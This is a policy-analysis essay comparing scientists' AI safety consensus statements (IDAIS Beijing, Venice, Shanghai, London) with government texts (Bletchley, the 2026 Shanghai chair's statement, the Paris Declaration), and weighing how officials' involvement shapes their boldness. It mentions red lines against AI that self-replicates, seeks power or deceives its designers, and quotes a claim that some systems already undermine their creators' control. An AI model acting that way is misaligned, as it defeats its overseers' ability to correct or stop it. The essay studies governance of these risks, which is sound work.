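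But the new dialogue also weakens one argument for inviting that official, which was that a well-connected professor had no negotiator to call. A briefing after the meeting is now more likely to reach someone who can use it, so the situation is closer to the Israeli–Palestinian cases that Çuhadar studied. The briefing would still fail if none of its recipients understood it, which is a real danger while economic officials run the dialogue.

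An open channel between the governments should make attendance at scientist dialogues easier to authorise. A civil servant who wants to spend three days with Chinese scientists can point to an agreement between the presidents, and a Chinese professor can do the same on a travel application. The Asia Society finds that US officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, so the American side has plenty of room to improve. But a government with its own channel might prefer to keep all discussion of AI within it. China's commerce ministry has said that follow-up on AI will go through the trade consultations, and an official could read that as a reason to decline a convenor's invitation.

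The greater risk is that a scientists' meeting becomes a rehearsal for negotiation. For example, a Chinese researcher might remark that her country could accept a much lower threshold for reporting incidents. An American official who will discuss that threshold with China next month might take the remark as Beijing's fallback position, and the researcher's own ministry might blame her for revealing it, even if she was only thinking aloud. Both governments would then have a reason to coordinate beforehand what their scientists say, as they did for the nuclear dialogue.

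If the two governments use the official talks only to exchange testing methods, as Sheehan's approach implies, a scientist's stray remark gives away very little. But if they start to bargain over limits on AI models, as McGuire hopes, almost anything a scientist says about what is feasible could matter to the other side's negotiators.

### The case for keeping more distance

A convenor could conclude that scientists should move further from governments now that governments are talking to each other. Officials no longer need a scientists' meeting to hear from the other side, so their attendance achieves less than it did, while any harm to candor is at least as great as before. Scientists could concentrate on what the official talks leave out. The Asia Society expects those talks to begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and to reach the loss of human control over AI only in the most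 optimistic scenario. IDAIS has worked on loss of control for years.

Scientists who work apart from officials can also tell both governments that an agreed standard is too weak. This would be much harder for people who had helped officials draft the standard or who hoped to be invited to the next round.

Without scientists in the talks, the governments may settle technical questions badly. They could, for example, set the threshold for the incident line so low that both sides start ignoring alerts, or so high that a serious incident triggers none. Scientists could reduce this risk by sending written advice, but they might not learn which questions the officials were stuck on.

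The argument for keeping officials at a distance is much more convincing for negotiators than for the people who test models. A negotiator has a position to protect and will use what she hears. An evaluator from CAISI has less to bargain with and could help the negotiators understand what the scientists meant. The evaluator would not be a neutral party, though, because CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are sometimes politicised. A convenor who wants one American official to attend would probably do better to ask for the evaluator.

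A convenor should also be slow to redesign a scientists' meeting around the new dialogue. The Geneva talks ended after one meeting, and a forum that had planned its agenda and guest list around them would have had to redo both.

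## Whether statements written without officials say more

At IDAIS's Beijing meeting in March 2024, scientists listed five things that AI systems should never do or be able to do. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed four months earlier, set no such limits. This contrast supports the idea that statements are bolder when no officials help draft them, but later texts support it much less. By 2026 the scientists had stopped adding prohibitions, and a group of governments and companies had made a few commitments that went beyond what the scientists asked for that year.

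### Six texts compared

Five questions help separate a bold statement from a vague one: does it name a capability that AI systems must not have, set a threshold or a number, give a duty to a particular actor such as AI developers, propose a way to verify compliance, or mention loss of control? Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

Three of the six texts come from IDAIS. The Beijing text is its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). IDAIS has summarised the Shanghai statement of July 2025, and Concordia AI has quoted some of the statement's main lines. Tsinghua AIR published the London statement of April 2026 in English and Chinese.

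The other three are official. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. China hosted the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives its text. A host can issue a chair's statement without the guests' signatures. The newest text is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the leaders of nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on November 9. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

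| Text | Prohibited capability | Threshold or number | Duty for a named actor | Verification | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, Beijing 2024 | Yes, such as AI that can "copy or improve itself" without approval | "at least one third" of AI research budgets for safety | "The onus should be on developers" to show that red lines will hold | Yes, "an international audit" of national rules | Yes, "misuse and loss of control" |
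| Scientists, Shanghai 2025 | Asks for "Global Verifiable Red Lines"; the organisers' summary lists none | None in the organisers' summary | Developers must test and monitor advanced models | Yes, with an international body to coordinate it | Yes, AI may "escape our control" |
| Scientists, London 2026 | No | Predicts new attack capabilities "within the next year" but sets no limit | Many, for governments and developers | Each leading country tests models itself | Once, in the last paragraph |
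| Governments, Bletchley 2023 | No | No | Developers have a special responsibility for safety | No, though risks are "best addressed through international cooperation" | Indirectly, as unintended problems of control |
| Chair's statement, Shanghai 2026 | No | No | Leading companies "should advance R&D with prudence" | No | Indirectly, AI should stay "under human control" |
| Governments and companies, Paris 2026 | No | No | Developers must be able "to shut down model operations" | Yes, "independent third-party evaluation" | Yes, "including loss of control" |

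Only the Beijing scientists named capabilities to prohibit. Besides self-replication, their red lines cover AI that seeks power, substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction, carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or misleads its designers and regulators about any of these dangers. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules passed the international audit. None of the three official texts contains anything like a trade penalty.

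But a bold red line can still be vague. The World Economic Forum (2025) suggests that a red line should be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross and the same everywhere. The Beijing statement's ban on AI that "unduly" increases its own power is unclear because the scientists didn't define "unduly". Their line on cyberattacks depends on "serious financial losses" but gives no amount. The line on copying is better, since an evaluator can test in a closed environment whether a model can copy itself to another machine.

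Asking about prohibited capabilities also favours the scientists, because governments more often prohibit *uses* of AI. A government might forbid using AI to attack a power grid, whereas the Beijing scientists would forbid AI that can attack one unaided. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions on uses and 24 on capabilities. Ten of the 24 come from the United Arab Emirates, so officials sometimes write the kind of ban that scientists want.

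### How the scientists' demands changed

The first IDAIS statement, from Oxford in 2023, was in one respect stricter than the Beijing statement. According to the text CHAI published, the scientists wanted red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy, if the system crossed one. They didn't say where the lines should be. The Beijing scientists specified the lines but left out the automatic shutdown. Two texts by overlapping groups aren't enough to show whether the prospect of meeting Chinese officials the next day contributed to this difference.

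In Venice that September, the scientists worked on how to enforce the existing red lines and added no new ones. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if it ran in conditions the safety case didn't cover.

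The Venice scientists also wanted research on how countries could check each other's claims, for example through audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. This is the most detailed enforcement plan in the series, and a serving official, Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media regulator, signed it. Her signature is limited evidence against the idea that officials always weaken a text, because a regulator from the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are, would have had much more to lose by signing.

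Some of the Venice wording is softer than Beijing's. It says the international community "should consider" setting up the new processes, and that research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of spending on AI, a phrase that almost any amount could satisfy. The Beijing text asked for at least a third. The comparison isn't exact, because the Beijing figure applied to the budgets of developers and government funders, while the Venice wording applied to new international funds.

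The Shanghai statement is bold in what it says about current AI systems. Concordia AI points out that earlier IDAIS statements mostly put the risks in the future, whereas this one asserts that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them. The two CAICT signatories endorsed this alarming claim despite their closeness to the industry ministry. But it would be much easier for the ministry to agree that some models deceive their makers than to ban one.

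### London and Paris, line by line

The London and Paris texts are the best pair to compare closely, because they are less than seven months apart and both deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The London scientists were stricter than the Paris signatories about releasing new models. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, "building on existing frameworks", but didn't commit to capability triggers or release delays. They did agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which the London scientists hadn't requested.

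The difference is similar for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The scientists wanted delays especially for these, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded. In Paris, developers acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards but added that the benefits of open-weight development should be preserved. Hugging Face and Mistral AI, whose businesses depend partly on open models, were among the signatories.

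The Paris text is stronger on stopping a dangerous model. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", while the London scientists proposed nothing similar. The commitment still falls well short of what the Oxford scientists wanted, because it requires companies to be able to stop a model without specifying when they must.

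Both groups wanted outsiders to test models. The London scientists wanted public authorities to get early access to models with dangerous biological capabilities, so that developers wouldn't make the important judgements alone. The Paris text promises independent evaluation in one paragraph, but another weakens this by saying developers will support it "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets evaluators in on its own terms could agree to that without changing what it does.

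The Paris signatories also slightly weakened their position on incidents. They first committed to information sharing and early warning, but two sentences later they only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The scientists had asked governments to build ways of sharing signs of AI-enabled attacks, and called arrangements between the leading AI countries "essential". They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility.

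The expectation that statements written without officials say more fails most clearly on loss of control. The Paris signatories put it in the first of their three main commitments, whereas the scientists mentioned it once, as one of the broader risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The Paris text also includes confidential channels for whistleblowers and a promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, neither of which is in the London statement.

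The scientists described the danger much more directly than the Paris text, which makes no prediction. Besides their forecast about attack capabilities, they wrote that "some damage is now likely". A president would find it awkward to sign a forecast that his own country's hospitals or power grid will probably be damaged.

Even the figures in the scientists' London statement differ between languages. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua AIR printed above it, has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation error, but it suggests that nobody checked the figures closely in both languages.

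### Texts that governments can influence but not control

Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The writers have full discretion over the content, so they can keep a sentence even if a government's nominee objects to it.

China Daily reports that the 2026 edition also makes no specific policy recommendations and aims to provide shared evidence for decisions. It would therefore seem cautious in a comparison of red lines, even though its writers are free to describe the dangers as bluntly as the evidence allows. Like the CAICT signatures in Shanghai, this suggests that governments tolerate blunt findings more easily than blunt demands.

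A convenor could copy this design by asking ministries to comment on a draft in writing, then publishing the comments alongside the scientists' replies. Readers could then see which sentences officials disliked and whether the scientists changed them in response.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted, and it covers only what researchers should study. Stuart Russell, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote it and have also signed IDAIS statements, so its narrower scope reflects the task they were given more than any difference in their views.

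### Other reasons for the difference

Scientists can ask for costly measures because most of them won't have to pay for them. When the Beijing statement came out, Concordia AI noted that it contained no binding requirements, so it didn't commit Zhipu or ByteDance to anything, even though people from both companies had signed it. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang both signed the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety, but each asked for less when speaking for himself. They may have seen the higher figure as an opening bid, or not thought it worth arguing about.

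The companies that signed in Paris would have to build the shutdown mechanisms and give the evaluators access, so their lawyers have a reason to add "as appropriate" whether or not any official is present. If IDAIS asked the same companies to sign the Beijing red lines as binding promises, the lines would probably end up with similar qualifications.

The strength of a statement also depends on who is invited. IDAIS's founders had warned publicly about extreme risks from AI, and they invited people who take those risks seriously. A group of scientists picked at random from a large AI conference might well write a weaker statement than a group of worried officials.

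Governments also have to agree on wording that every signatory will accept. The Bletchley Declaration needed the agreement of both the United States and China, while the Paris text needed neither, which may explain why the Paris commitments are more specific. IDAIS statements require agreement too, but a scientist who dislikes a draft can leave her name off without much fuss. When a government refuses to sign, newspapers report it, so the host will often cut a sentence to avoid a refusal.

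Officials speaking alone can be blunter than the texts their governments agree on, as China's ambassador to the United Nations showed in 2023 with the remark about a "stop button". Three years later, the chair's statement from Shanghai did not turn to AI's security risks until the seventh of its fifteen points, after innovation, industry, open source, data, energy and jobs. China had more control over that text than over most joint declarations, so the need for consensus can't fully explain its caution. The conference was also meant to attract developing countries and sell China's technology, which made a list of prohibitions unlikely.

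A 2025 workshop in Athens avoided the need for consensus. Its participants, who included people from governments, discussed red lines on loss of control, cyberattacks and AI that runs critical infrastructure by itself. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records the ideas that "gathered notable support" and makes clear that not everyone agreed with them. An official could therefore attend without endorsing anything. This seems a good way to include officials and still publish specific proposals, although readers can't tell which ones the officials supported.

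### Whether the scientists held back in London

Three of the five Beijing red lines are about what an AI system might do on its own initiative: copy or improve itself, seek power and deceive people. The London statement is almost entirely about criminals, terrorists and other people misusing AI. It also leaves out the international audit in the Beijing statement and the international body in the Shanghai one. The word "verification" still appears, but it refers to checking users' identities and proving that software is correct, not to checking whether a country complies.

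These changes would have suited both governments. At the United Nations in September 2025, a Chinese diplomat expressed concern about terrorists misusing AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. At the same Security Council meeting, Michael Kratsios of the White House said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. Anyone who wanted both governments to listen the following spring had good reason to start with terrorists and leave out the international body.

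But recent events could have led the scientists to write the same text. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos's discoveries in the month of the meeting, and the London scientists wrote that AI could now find weaknesses in "every major operating system and browser". People who expect serious attacks within a year would want to write about them whatever governments thought. The statement also isn't especially deferential, since it asks for legal limits on when companies may release their models.

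The participants could settle the question by describing what they left out. The scientists were moderating their demands for absent officials if someone proposed an international audit and a colleague replied that Washington would never accept it, but not if nobody raised the idea because everyone was worried about hospitals.

If the scientists did hold back, keeping officials out of the drafting didn't prevent it. Simon found the same habit among Track 2 specialists in Asia. A convenor who wants a bolder text may need to tell the scientists that nobody expects a ministry to agree with it.

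### What bold wording is worth if no government adopts it

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that Bengio and Russell support, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Neither the chair's statement from Shanghai nor the Paris Declaration contains a red line. So far, the Beijing red lines have gained very little acceptance from governments.

Companies and laboratories can adopt a proposal without waiting for governments, and the best example is in China. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed warning lines and red lines for AI in July 2024. They were part of what he calls the "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in step with capability. Two researchers from his laboratory signed the Venice statement that September. In December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) set out rules for early-warning thresholds in nearly the same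 words as the Venice text. The rules call for basic testing of models below the thresholds and more rigorous assurance for models above them.

In July 2025 the laboratory put the idea into practice by publishing a risk framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication, deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons. An accompanying technical report tested 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. Concordia AI reports that an official from China's economic planning agency praised the 45-degree law that month as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety work.

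IDAIS can't take all the credit, because Zhou proposed his lines before the Venice meeting and may have influenced its text. But the overlap in wording is specific evidence of influence, which IDAIS's organisers haven't offered for governments. The overlap also depended on the scientists naming something evaluators can test for, such as self-replication, rather than giving advice like "advance R&D with prudence", which is too vague to test.

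Precise demands are useful to critics too. A journalist or legislator can compare the Venice procedure with the Paris Declaration and ask why there is no threshold above which a developer needs approval. The Bletchley Declaration would not prompt that question, because almost any policy is compatible with it.

A weaker rule that governments enforce is still better than a red line that nobody adopts. If the Paris companies build ways to stop their models during training, that could prevent more harm than a stricter statement that no company follows. The Paris signatories credited several earlier efforts with laying the groundwork, including the company commitments made in Seoul in 2024 and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They didn't mention IDAIS, although three years earlier its scientists had asked for the ability to shut down dangerous systems.
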